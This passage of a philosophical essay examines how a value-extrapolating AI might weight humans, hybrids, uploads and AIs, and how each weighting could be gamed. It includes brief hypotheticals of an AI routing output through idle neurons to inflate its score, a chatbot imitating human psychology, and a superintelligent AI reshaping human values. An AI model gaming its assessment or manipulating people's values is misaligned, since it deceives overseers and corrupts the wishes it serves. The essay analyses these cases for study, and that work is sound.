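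Counting operations instead of neurons would exclude tissue that does nothing, but she could give the tissue something trivial to do. If her brain performs $10^{15}$ operations per second and her hardware performs $10^{16}$, her $s$ is 0.09. She could make cultured neurons pass meaningless signals back and forth until they added $9 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second. This would raise her $s$ to 0.5 without changing her thoughts.

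Even a measure of causal contribution can be gamed. Suppose an AI in a data centre sends every result through a thin layer of living neurons, which only pass it on, and engineers build the system so that nothing gets out if the layer fails. When a system needs both of its two parts to produce any output, the Shapley value assigns half the credit to each, so this AI would have $s = 0.5$ even though it did all its thinking on chips.

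Refusing treatment may be the most harmful way to keep a high score. Suppose a man has lost much of his memory after a stroke, and an implant could restore it by taking over 30 percent of his thinking. With $w = s$, he would lose 30 percent of his vote if he accepted the implant. If he refused, he would keep his full vote, but his memory would stay damaged. People who already had implants might switch them off before each measurement, or have them removed.

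Each trick raises or protects a being's weight $w_i$ in the sum $\sum w_i v_i$ without changing what the being wants, $v_i$, so its existing aims get the whole benefit. The man who refuses the implant gives up his memory to do this, while the hybrid with the tank only has to buy the tank.

### Does it pay to adopt human values?

Raising similarity can be more costly, because part of what the designer measures is what the being wants. Suppose an artificial being starts at $m = 0.4$ and moves a fraction $t$ of the way towards human values. For simplicity, suppose that its score rises steadily to 1, and that its original aims keep a share $1 - t$ of its concern. With $w = m$, the influence of those original aims is

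$$(0.4 + 0.6t)(1 - t)$$

| Fraction converted, $t$ | Weight | Influence of original aims | Influence of human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 0.50 | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |

The influence of the being's original aims rises by at most about 4 percent, when $t = 1/6$. Beyond $t = 1/3$, those aims have less influence than if the being had never changed. A being that really converts to gain weight therefore mostly defeats its own purpose, like a spammer who removes the malware link.

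This protection is weaker against stranger beings. If the starting score is $m_0$, partial conversion helps the original aims whenever $m_0$ is below 0.5, and the most influence they can reach is

$$\frac{1}{4(1 - m_0)}$$

A being that starts at 0.1 could give up 44 percent of its original aims and raise the influence of the rest to 0.28, nearly three times what its aims had before. The result also depends on the shape of the score. With the earlier curve $m = e^{-D^2/20}$, a being that starts at 0.4 does best by converting about a quarter of the way, which raises the influence of its original aims to 0.45, and it remains better off than at the start until it has converted almost halfway. In all these cases, though, much of the added weight goes to human values, which is presumably what the designer wanted.

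### Cheaper ways to look similar

A being can gain weight while giving up little if it changes only what doesn't matter to it. With the same curve, $m = 0.4$ means that $D^2$ is about 18.3. Suppose the being cares about one disputed question, and its views on that question account for a tenth of $D^2$. If it removed every other difference, by adopting a human memory span, sense of humour and so on, its score would rise to 0.91. Its weight would more than double, and it would still vote the same way on the question. The uploads in the earlier vote, which think 10 standard deviations faster than people, could easily do this by slowing down.

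A designer could prevent this by scoring only the values that are relevant to the question. But then $m$ would measure little except agreement with the baseline, and the majority would count twice.

Imitation is even easier, because the being changes only its behaviour. The chatbot in the Finnish Turing test needed just a suitable prompt. Inspecting a being's internal processes would make pretending harder, but a being that knew what the inspectors looked for could change those processes too.

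A being could also convert sincerely but arrange to change back. It might leave a copy of its old values with a friend, with instructions to restore them after the measurement. This gains the being nothing if the AI records its score and its wishes at the same moment, because its wishes are then the human ones. The plan works if the AI scores beings once and asks again later what they want, as it might if the base stayed open. The being could also give itself a tendency to return to its old aims when it reflected for long enough. The high score earned by its present values would then give weight to its extrapolated values. To prevent this, the designer would have to measure similarity after extrapolation, when it is hardest to measure.

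### Gaming and real improvement

Some attempts to score higher are welcome. If a being sincerely and permanently comes to care about people, its higher $m$ is accurate. Hardt and colleagues don't allow for this, because their Jury wants to judge the Contestant as it was before it made any changes. That makes sense if parents who hear that books matter just buy some and leave them unread, but less sense if they start reading to their children every night.

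A designer could call a change an improvement if it affects what the metric is meant to track, and gaming if it affects only the score. For similarity, this test separates lasting conversion from pretence. For biological share, the answer depends on why the designer wanted to count tissue. Someone who agrees with Seth that consciousness may depend on living cells could see a real difference when a patient replaces an implant with a graft that does the same work. Adding neurons in a tank that only pass signals back and forth would be harder to defend as an improvement, though it isn't obvious that they would feel nothing. A designer who chose $s$ only because it was convenient has no target, so they can't distinguish gaming from improvement.

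Even sincere change can be a bad result. Weighting by distance from the average gave the autistic adult in the earlier example a smaller vote than an ordinary adult. If autistic people could get a larger vote by becoming more typical, some would feel pressure to do so. The designer would have accidentally made people more alike, and the AI would have fewer different wishes to learn from.

### Changing the humans instead

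A being that doesn't want to become more like people could try to make people more like itself. Suppose it starts at $m = 0.4$ and persuades humanity to move a quarter of the way towards its position. If the designer recalculates the baseline, the being's score rises to 0.60 although it has not changed. The people it persuaded now partly share its aims, so it gains from their votes as well as its own.

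Dearnaley described a more general form of this problem in 2023 and restated it in 2026. An AI that tries to do what humans want will also affect what they want, so its goal changes as it acts. Dearnaley compares it to a self-driving car that steers wherever a weathervane on its front points. People already influence one another's values through upbringing, religion and advertising. A superintelligent AI could do so with messages tailored to each person, and later with drugs, genetic engineering and brain implants.

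According to a standard argument, an intelligent agent will protect its goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. Dearnaley thinks this doesn't protect human values when the AI's goal is to give people what they want, because the AI still has that goal after their wants have changed. It might even achieve its goal better if people came to want things that were easy to provide. Even if each generation approved of the next small edit to human nature, the last generation might have values that the first would have found appalling.

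Telling the AI not to influence anyone wouldn't be enough, because nobody can say what people would value in a world with all the AI's technology but no AI. Freezing values as they were just before the AI arrived would be clearer, but people at that time would have had little experience of things like uploading. Slowing the changes would only delay the drift. Dearnaley tentatively prefers something that keeps pulling values back towards today's, or towards those that come from our present genes. He recognises that it is presumptuous for one generation to do this to all later ones.

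A superintelligent AI would probably see the danger, but to prevent it, the AI would need a reason to put the wishes of people today above those of people in a century. An instruction to do what humans want doesn't provide that reason.

The two metrics give very different results if a company edits the values of a tenth of humanity. The edited people still have fully biological brains, so with $w = s$ they get a tenth of the votes. With $w = m$ and a fixed baseline, each of them might score 0.5, like the human with engineered values among the six test beings. Everyone else scores about 0.95, so the edited people's share falls to 5.5 percent. This advantage of similarity disappears if the baseline moves with the population.

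### A cutoff date and limits on copies

The simplest defence is to use everyone's scores from a date before anyone had a reason to cheat. One commenter under Dai's story suggested the date when coherent extrapolated volition was first introduced, which would be 2004. Nobody born since then would count. Later changes would be ignored even if people made them for honest reasons, so the man who needs a memory implant could accept it without losing weight, but a sincere convert would keep an old, low score.

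A cutoff date could also remove the reward for killing rivals, as long as the AI included people who were alive on that date and have since died. The AI would need enough information about them to extrapolate their wishes. Another commenter compared weight to an inheritance, where an heir who kills another heir after the owner's death usually forfeits their own share. A similar rule might discourage murder, but it couldn't be applied in time if nobody caught the murderer before the AI acted.

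For beings who arrive after the cutoff, the designer might limit the number of copies. This would be hard to enforce. Dr. Evil's whole archive fits into the storage for a few hundred minds, so inspectors would have to be able to search every large computer. A limit would also prevent harmless copying, such as the scientist's branches or a backup before an operation. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies, which is less intrusive than banning all copying, but somebody would still have to find out which minds were copies.

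### Checking what the tissue does

An auditor could detect idle tissue by silencing it briefly and seeing whether anything changed. The layer of neurons in the data centre would pass this test because silencing it would stop everything, so the auditor would have to replace it with a plain wire instead. If the AI worked just as well afterwards, the neurons were only carrying signals and should get no credit for thinking.

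The substitute has to be very simple. If the auditor could use a sophisticated chip, a good enough one might replace any neuron in anyone's head without changing how they behaved, and the test would imply that nobody's neurons think. Ordinary brains also contain long fibres that mostly carry signals, so a strict auditor would give unmodified people less credit for their tissue too. This wouldn't change their scores, since a person with no hardware scores 1 however much of the tissue counts, but it would lower the scores of hybrids.

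The larger burden is on the people being examined. To prove that they deserved a vote, they would have to let auditors switch off parts of their minds, perhaps repeatedly. People with no implants could skip the procedure. It would be hard to persuade hybrids that this was fair, and the sickest might be unable to go through with it.

### Secret and changing criteria

Beings can't deliberately change themselves to fit a definition they don't know. Manheim recommends secrecy for some purposes and gives the example of school exams, where examiners write new questions every year. But secrecy becomes less effective over time, because people can work out from the results what the examiners reward. Hardt and colleagues make the same objection and add that the details may leak. Secrecy would work better for an AI that extrapolated humanity once than for one that recalculated the weights every year.

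Keeping the definition secret until the end stops beings from gaming it, but also undoes the remedy for gerrymandering, because the designer can change the definition to suit a favoured side. Choosing the criteria after everyone has acted, which Manheim calls post-hoc specification, has the same benefit and risk. He suggests limiting this to part of the metric, such as the importance of each feature, and having someone who isn't directly involved decide.

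Random choice deals with both problems better. A designer could publish all 60 versions of biological share in advance, record everyone's details on a fixed date, and then choose one version by public lottery. The designer couldn't pick the winning version, and a hybrid who bought idle neurons would benefit only if the lottery chose a version that counted them. Manheim notes that specifying the random procedure in advance reduces worries about corruption, but that people may see the outcome as unfair. That objection is reasonable, since the hybrids' votes could depend on whether the lottery picked neurons or watts. Averaging the 60 versions would remove the luck, but beings could then change themselves to raise their average share.

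Several measures used together are harder to game if they have different weaknesses. Manheim warns that adding school subjects doesn't help if pupils cheat in every exam, and adding conversation tests wouldn't help against a chatbot that can pretend in all of them. Another option is to stop giving extra rewards for scores above some point. If everyone above 0.8 got a full vote, a hybrid at 0.85 would have no reason to buy more tissue, and a person with a small implant would keep a full vote.

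A limit like this tends to become a target. Manheim cites the rules on how many hours airline crews may work, which led airlines to schedule people as close to the maximum as they could. If a score of 0.8 earned a full vote, makers of artificial minds would probably aim for 0.8 and no higher. The designer could respond by raising the limit, as the school did with its books, but people with honest scores between the old and new limits would then lose part of their votes.

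## Would it be better to combine the two metrics or to use neither?

Adding idle neurons in a tank raises a hybrid's biological share without making her mind more human, and an upload can become more psychologically similar to people by slowing itself down, without gaining any living cells. Because each trick raises only one score, a designer might hope that combining the metrics would make cheating harder. The simplest ways to combine $s$ and $m$ are to take their average, product, minimum or maximum. The table applies these rules to the six test beings.

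| Being | Average | Product | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified adult | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Hybrid with a cognitive implant | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Faithful upload | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Dish of human neurons | 0.50 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 1 |
| Fully biological human with engineered values | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Language model trained on human text | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

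A designer unsure whether tissue or similarity matters could defend the average as an expected value. If each view has an even chance of being right, the upload is equally likely to deserve 0.95 of a vote or nothing, which averages to 0.48. But 0.48 is the wrong weight on either view. The average also ranks the dish slightly above the upload. At 5,000 neurons each, 16 billion dishes would contain about as many neurons as 930 human brains, yet they would have as much weight as 8 billion people with full votes. Weight has no effect unless a being has preferences, but somebody might engineer simple ones into the cells.

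The product of the two scores and the smaller of the two both require living tissue and a human psychology. Nobody can therefore gain votes by growing tissue in dishes, which lacks a human psychology, or by copying uploads, which lack living tissue. But the faithful upload gets no vote, as when only tissue counts, and infants and people with dementia get less than a full vote, as when only similarity counts. The product also has the fault of compounding small differences, which leaves the hybrid with 0.72 of a vote, less than either of her scores.

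Neither rule prevents cheating. The earlier data-centre AI got $s = 0.5$ from its thin layer of living neurons. With $m = 0.4$, it would get 0.2 of a vote under the product and 0.4 under the smaller score. A company could gain hundreds of thousands of votes by building a million of them.

Taking the larger score protects people best, because a high score on either metric is enough. The upload gets nearly a full vote, infants and people with dementia get a full one because their brains are fully biological, and a woman never falls below 0.95 as surgeons replace her neurons one by one. But the dish also gets a full vote, and so do people whose values a company has edited. Requiring a minimum similarity would exclude the dish, but it would exclude infants too, since both score near zero on it.

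In the earlier vote, where the upload supported a plan that the adult and the hybrid opposed, the plan passes if the two scores are combined by taking the larger one ($+0.18$). It fails if they are combined by taking the average ($-0.23$), the product ($-0.62$) or the smaller score ($-0.64$). The designer can therefore also influence the result by choosing the rule. The 60 versions of biological share, 232,100 versions of similarity and four ways to combine them give about 56 million possible definitions.

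### Equal votes above a threshold

In ordinary elections, a person either qualifies to vote or doesn't, and a brilliant voter gets the same ballot as a confused one. The philosophical version of this idea is Rawls's "range property", which someone either has or lacks even though it depends on qualities that come in degrees. For example, adulthood depends on age, but people aged 19 and 90 are equally adults.

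Rawls held that people are equals because they are "moral persons". Andersson (2022) explains in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality* that being a moral person depends on having enough of two capacities. One is the capacity to form and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. The other is a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand and act on fair rules and normally the desire to do so.

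Critics say that Rawls gave no good reason for ignoring differences above the threshold. If a capacity gives people status because it is valuable, more of it should give them more status, which leads back to graded weights. Andersson replies that the threshold matters because of what it allows people to do. Distributive justice concerns how people who work together should share the benefits and burdens. Anyone who can understand and keep the rules can take part, and having an unusually fine sense of justice doesn't make someone more of a participant.

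This is a good answer for the problem Andersson addresses, but that problem is much narrower than the AI's. Andersson accepts that a similar defence would be highly implausible for morality as a whole, and the AI would decide nearly everything, including how to treat people who can't take part in this kind of cooperation. Someone born with a severe cognitive disability might fall below the threshold. Andersson allows that such a person could have other claims of justice, but without a vote they would depend on others to press those claims.

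The philosopher Christie Hartley proposes a lower standard, by which people can cooperate if they recognise and respond to each other. People with severe mental disabilities do this when they contribute companionship to family life. Andersson treats this as a different kind of cooperation with its own principles. Hartley's standard seems more suitable for a vote on the whole future, though many animals might also meet it.

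A threshold of this kind measures something other than humanness. The adult, the hybrid and the upload would all pass Rawls's test, regardless of how much of their thinking ran on tissue, and the dish would fail. The engineered human would pass if their designer had left them with a wish to keep fair agreements. The language model is a harder case because it can discuss justice fluently whether or not it wants to act justly, so imitation is still a problem.

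Rawls didn't specify the threshold, but he expected the overwhelming majority of people to meet it. Most people would therefore never need a test, but those near the threshold could gain or lose a whole vote. Rawls also included those with the potential to become moral persons, which protects infants but raises the question of whether an untrained neural network has the same potential. Bostrom and Shulman argue that potential has to mean more than technical possibility, because boulders would not have a special status even if somebody could turn one into a superintelligence. They suggest considering what would happen by default and how much would have to change, which are also matters of degree.

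### One vote per original person

Dearnaley's *3. Uploading* (2023) proposes one vote for each biological individual who existed before any copying. If a scan destroys her brain, her upload inherits her vote. If her brain survives, she, the upload, and any later copies share the vote. Dearnaley doesn't specify how they would share it, but an equal split among $k$ versions of her would give each a weight of $1/k$.

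This solves several problems. The woman with the replaced neurons keeps one vote throughout, infants and people with dementia have one each, and Dr. Evil's trillion copies share one. Dearnaley argues for it partly on practical grounds. Uploads would have human desires and would resent being second-class citizens. People who expected that treatment would refuse to upload, except perhaps to escape death, and would campaign for upload rights while they were still alive. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Dearnaley, 2025) adds that anyone might become terminally ill and choose uploading, so everyone has a reason to want fair rules for uploads.

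In *After Alignment*, a 2023 dialogue with Dearnaley, Seth Herd objects that two copies who have lived apart for a thousand years are clearly no longer the same person. Dearnaley answers that people who don't want to split their vote shouldn't copy themselves, since the rule is meant to discourage copying. That may be fair to the person who decides to make the copy, but it is less fair to the copy, who didn't choose to exist and may share only a distant past with the others.

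Sharing a vote can also leave copies poorly protected. Suppose a plan would greatly harm a thousand copies of one person, at $v = -1$ each, and mildly benefit two other people, at $v = +0.6$ each. The copies contribute $-1$ in total and the other two contribute $+1.2$, so the plan goes ahead.

Whether this is a mistake depends on a question Kent (2019) raises in *Replication Ethics*: if a computer ran exactly the same conscious life $N$ times, would that be $N$ times as valuable as running it once, or about equally valuable? Kent notes that copying one emulated person would probably be cheaper than scanning many people, so anyone who thought the value of identical lives added up would have a reason to make copies. If only one life's worth of value is at stake, giving identical copies a single vote between them seems right, but that reasoning doesn't extend to copies who have led different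 lives.

The rule doesn't cover minds that weren't copied from anyone. If somebody used AI to generate a new human-like mind, it might want a vote as much as an upload does, but it would have no original to inherit one from. For human-level AIs that want rights of their own, Dearnaley suggests a legal limit on their number, a requirement that they hold diverse views, "or something". Herd replies that the "or something" is critical and undeveloped.

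Herd also worries that whichever group creates voters fastest will eventually control the future, even if only biological humans can vote. Herd agrees that this is less of a danger with ordinary children, who often reject their parents' politics, but manufactured minds could be much more reliable in sharing their creators' views. Dearnaley calls the rule a "bandaid", which would be inadequate if having many babies and uploading them all became cheap.

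For a mind with a known human original, the rule mostly replaces a measure of humanness with a record of where the mind came from. Similarity still matters when someone has to decide whether a copy is good enough to inherit. Dearnaley would accept an accurate simulation built from data about a person, possibly made by adjusting a general AI model to imitate them. An inspector would then have to judge whether it was a faithful copy or only a chatbot that wrote like that person. This comparison is easier than the one behind $m$ because it has a definite baseline, and it doesn't reduce anyone's weight for being unlike the average human.

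### Limits on making new voters

Bostrom and Shulman would regulate copying and also limit the political power of illegal copies. They think digital minds may need different rules on reproduction because such minds are so easy to copy. Without limits on copying, a society that guaranteed everyone a basic income could soon be unable to afford it. They also suggest that closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, much as the law holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did.

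They also suggest that society should prefer to create minds whose combined wishes don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population. This would make the exact weights less important, because adding such minds would reverse fewer decisions. But someone would have to judge which minds conflict too much, and existing voters might use the rule to prevent anyone who disagreed with them from existing.

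These rules control who comes into existence, which reduces the need to grade voters. Enforcing them would require monitoring privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector that searches a machine, reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its other memories of the search.

*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that the original paper's list is an attempt to adapt the spirit of human rights to a world in which the underlying concepts won't survive. The objection also applies to giving each original person one vote. If minds routinely split, merged and exchanged memories, a merged mind might descend from a hundred people, and it would be unclear whether it should have a hundred votes or one.

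### Living humans as a point of agreement

Arbital defends Yudkowsky's default of giving living humans equal votes as a Schelling point, an option people can settle on because it stands out.

In the article's example, Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes instead of Bob's. To win support from Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, she has to convince them that her wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are. But if they want their own wishes represented, they would do better to insist that the AI extrapolate everyone's. The article compares this to two scientists whose estimates of an electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. They can still agree on how to weigh the evidence, especially before they know which answer it will support.

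People would find it hard to agree on either biological share or psychological similarity, because each comes in many versions that favour different people. The rule "one vote each" has far fewer details to dispute.

The commenter who doubted that equal votes stand out so clearly also argued that, if the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they gain nothing by breaking the agreement. Equal votes would instead take influence away from nearly every AI researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to refuse. The commenter imagines becoming dictator tomorrow and trying to be fair. They could divide all resources equally or leave everything as it is, but people could justifiably object to either.

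This is a convincing prediction about bargaining, since powerful people rarely accept an equal share. But weighting people by their influence would require a way to measure influence, and that measure would be as easy to manipulate as a measure of humanness. Equal votes can be easier to agree on than most alternatives, even if other agreements are possible.

The argument from conflict, which justifies the default as a way to keep the peace, also becomes weaker if powerful nonhuman minds are left out. According to the Arbital article, one reason for leaving out other mammals is that they can't support the project, permit it or get angry about it. Uploads and capable AIs might be able to do all three. Bostrom and Shulman point out that some theories base morality on an agreement among those who can help or harm one another, and that very powerful AIs might have a stronger claim under such theories.

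Arbital gives other reasons for including infants and uncontacted tribes, who have no power over the project either. They will live in the future that the AI shapes, and ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead. Those reasons apply equally to an upload who is already running.

Great wealth might make all of this less important. Bostrom and Shulman compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to "super-beneficiaries" (minds that can benefit far more from resources than people can), and giving those minds 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. They think the last option could be over 90 percent as good for humans, from an ordinary human point of view, as getting everything, because digital minds would make the total so large. A guaranteed share would therefore protect people even if they had few votes, but somebody would still have to decide whether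 a hybrid was entitled to the human share. The commenter under the Arbital article says growth can't satisfy everyone, because many people care about what happens in the rest of the world, not just in their own lives.

If every living human has an equal vote, almost nobody alive today needs to be measured. Measurement is then an issue only in borderline cases, such as deciding whether the woman with the replaced brain still counts as a living human. Dearnaley's inheritance rule would settle her case without measuring her, because she was a living human before the operations and nobody else has her vote.

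### Letting an undisputed core decide

Designers could also start with people whose standing nobody disputes and let those people's extrapolated volition decide whom else to include. Yudkowsky would handle chimpanzees this way. The Arbital article warns that including other animals from the start could make an error permanent, whereas the original group could still add them later. The animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and the animals might outvote humans to create a world in which they rule over other suffering animals.

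Moret objects that anyone outside the core would count only as far as its members cared about them, and compares this to an AI that extrapolated only men's wishes. Digital minds would be in particular danger because they would be easy to copy and their suffering would be harder to recognise than a human's. Vast numbers of them could suffer before anyone in the core noticed or cared. If they had been in the base from the start, their own strong wish not to suffer would have counted against letting this happen.

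Moret also rejects the argument from error. We may be wrong about whether a being matters, but that uncertainty is a reason to include it, because some chance of harming it is worse than none.

The Arbital article concedes that the argument from error alone would also let the people building the AI extrapolate only their own wishes, on the theory that those wishes would add the rest of humanity if that was right. The article therefore relies on its claim about fairness among people who might otherwise fight. So the case for letting humans decide first is only as strong as the case that people could agree on starting with living humans.

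Whether wrongly admitting newcomers is harder to undo than wrongly excluding them depends on how many there are. If 8 billion people admitted a billion uploads and later agreed that this was a mistake, they could outvote the uploads by eight to one, but they couldn't outvote 100 billion digital minds. A core that wrongly excludes someone can always correct the mistake, but only if it wants to. Caution about early admission therefore makes much more sense for minds that somebody could mass-produce than for a few million hybrids.

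How well a core would protect outsiders depends on what its members would gain from neglecting them. Arbital predicts that a small minority who strongly oppose cruelty to animals would prevail, because most people would gain little from it. Suppose 5 people in 100 oppose a cruel practice at $v = -1$ and the other 95 gain $+0.02$ each. The total is $-5 + 1.9 = -3.1$, so the AI prevents the practice. If the 95 gained $+0.1$ each, the total would be $+4.5$ and the practice would continue. Cheap labour from digital minds could easily be worth that much to people. Extrapolation might correct the bias that participants showed against robots sent to die in mines, but we can't rely on it to remove a real conflict of interest.

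In 2004 Yudkowsky acknowledged that a selfish 80 percent of humanity could vote to let anyone with computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He would not write a rule against this into the first procedure, because he thinks programmers who fix the outcome in advance are taking over the world. The later Arbital article offers a fallback. If the contributors' extrapolated volition rejects the plan, the AI extrapolates humanity again, leaving out the parts that would ignore other people's welfare if they had unchecked power. The fallback selects for concern about others instead of humanness, but the contributors who trigger it are also members of the core.

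Moret's alternative also has risks. Moret concedes that an AI told to value digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to detect their suffering. Campaigning for their inclusion could also provoke a backlash that leaves them worse off.

Letting a core decide postpones the measurement of humanness. The core might still choose a metric, though it would presumably choose more wisely than today's designers. Designers would first have to decide whose humanness was undisputed. They could partly avoid this problem by running the first decision twice, with and without the disputed hybrids. If there were 10 million disputed hybrids and 8 billion others, and everyone cared equally strongly, the two results could differ only if the others were split more closely than about 50.06% to 49.94%.
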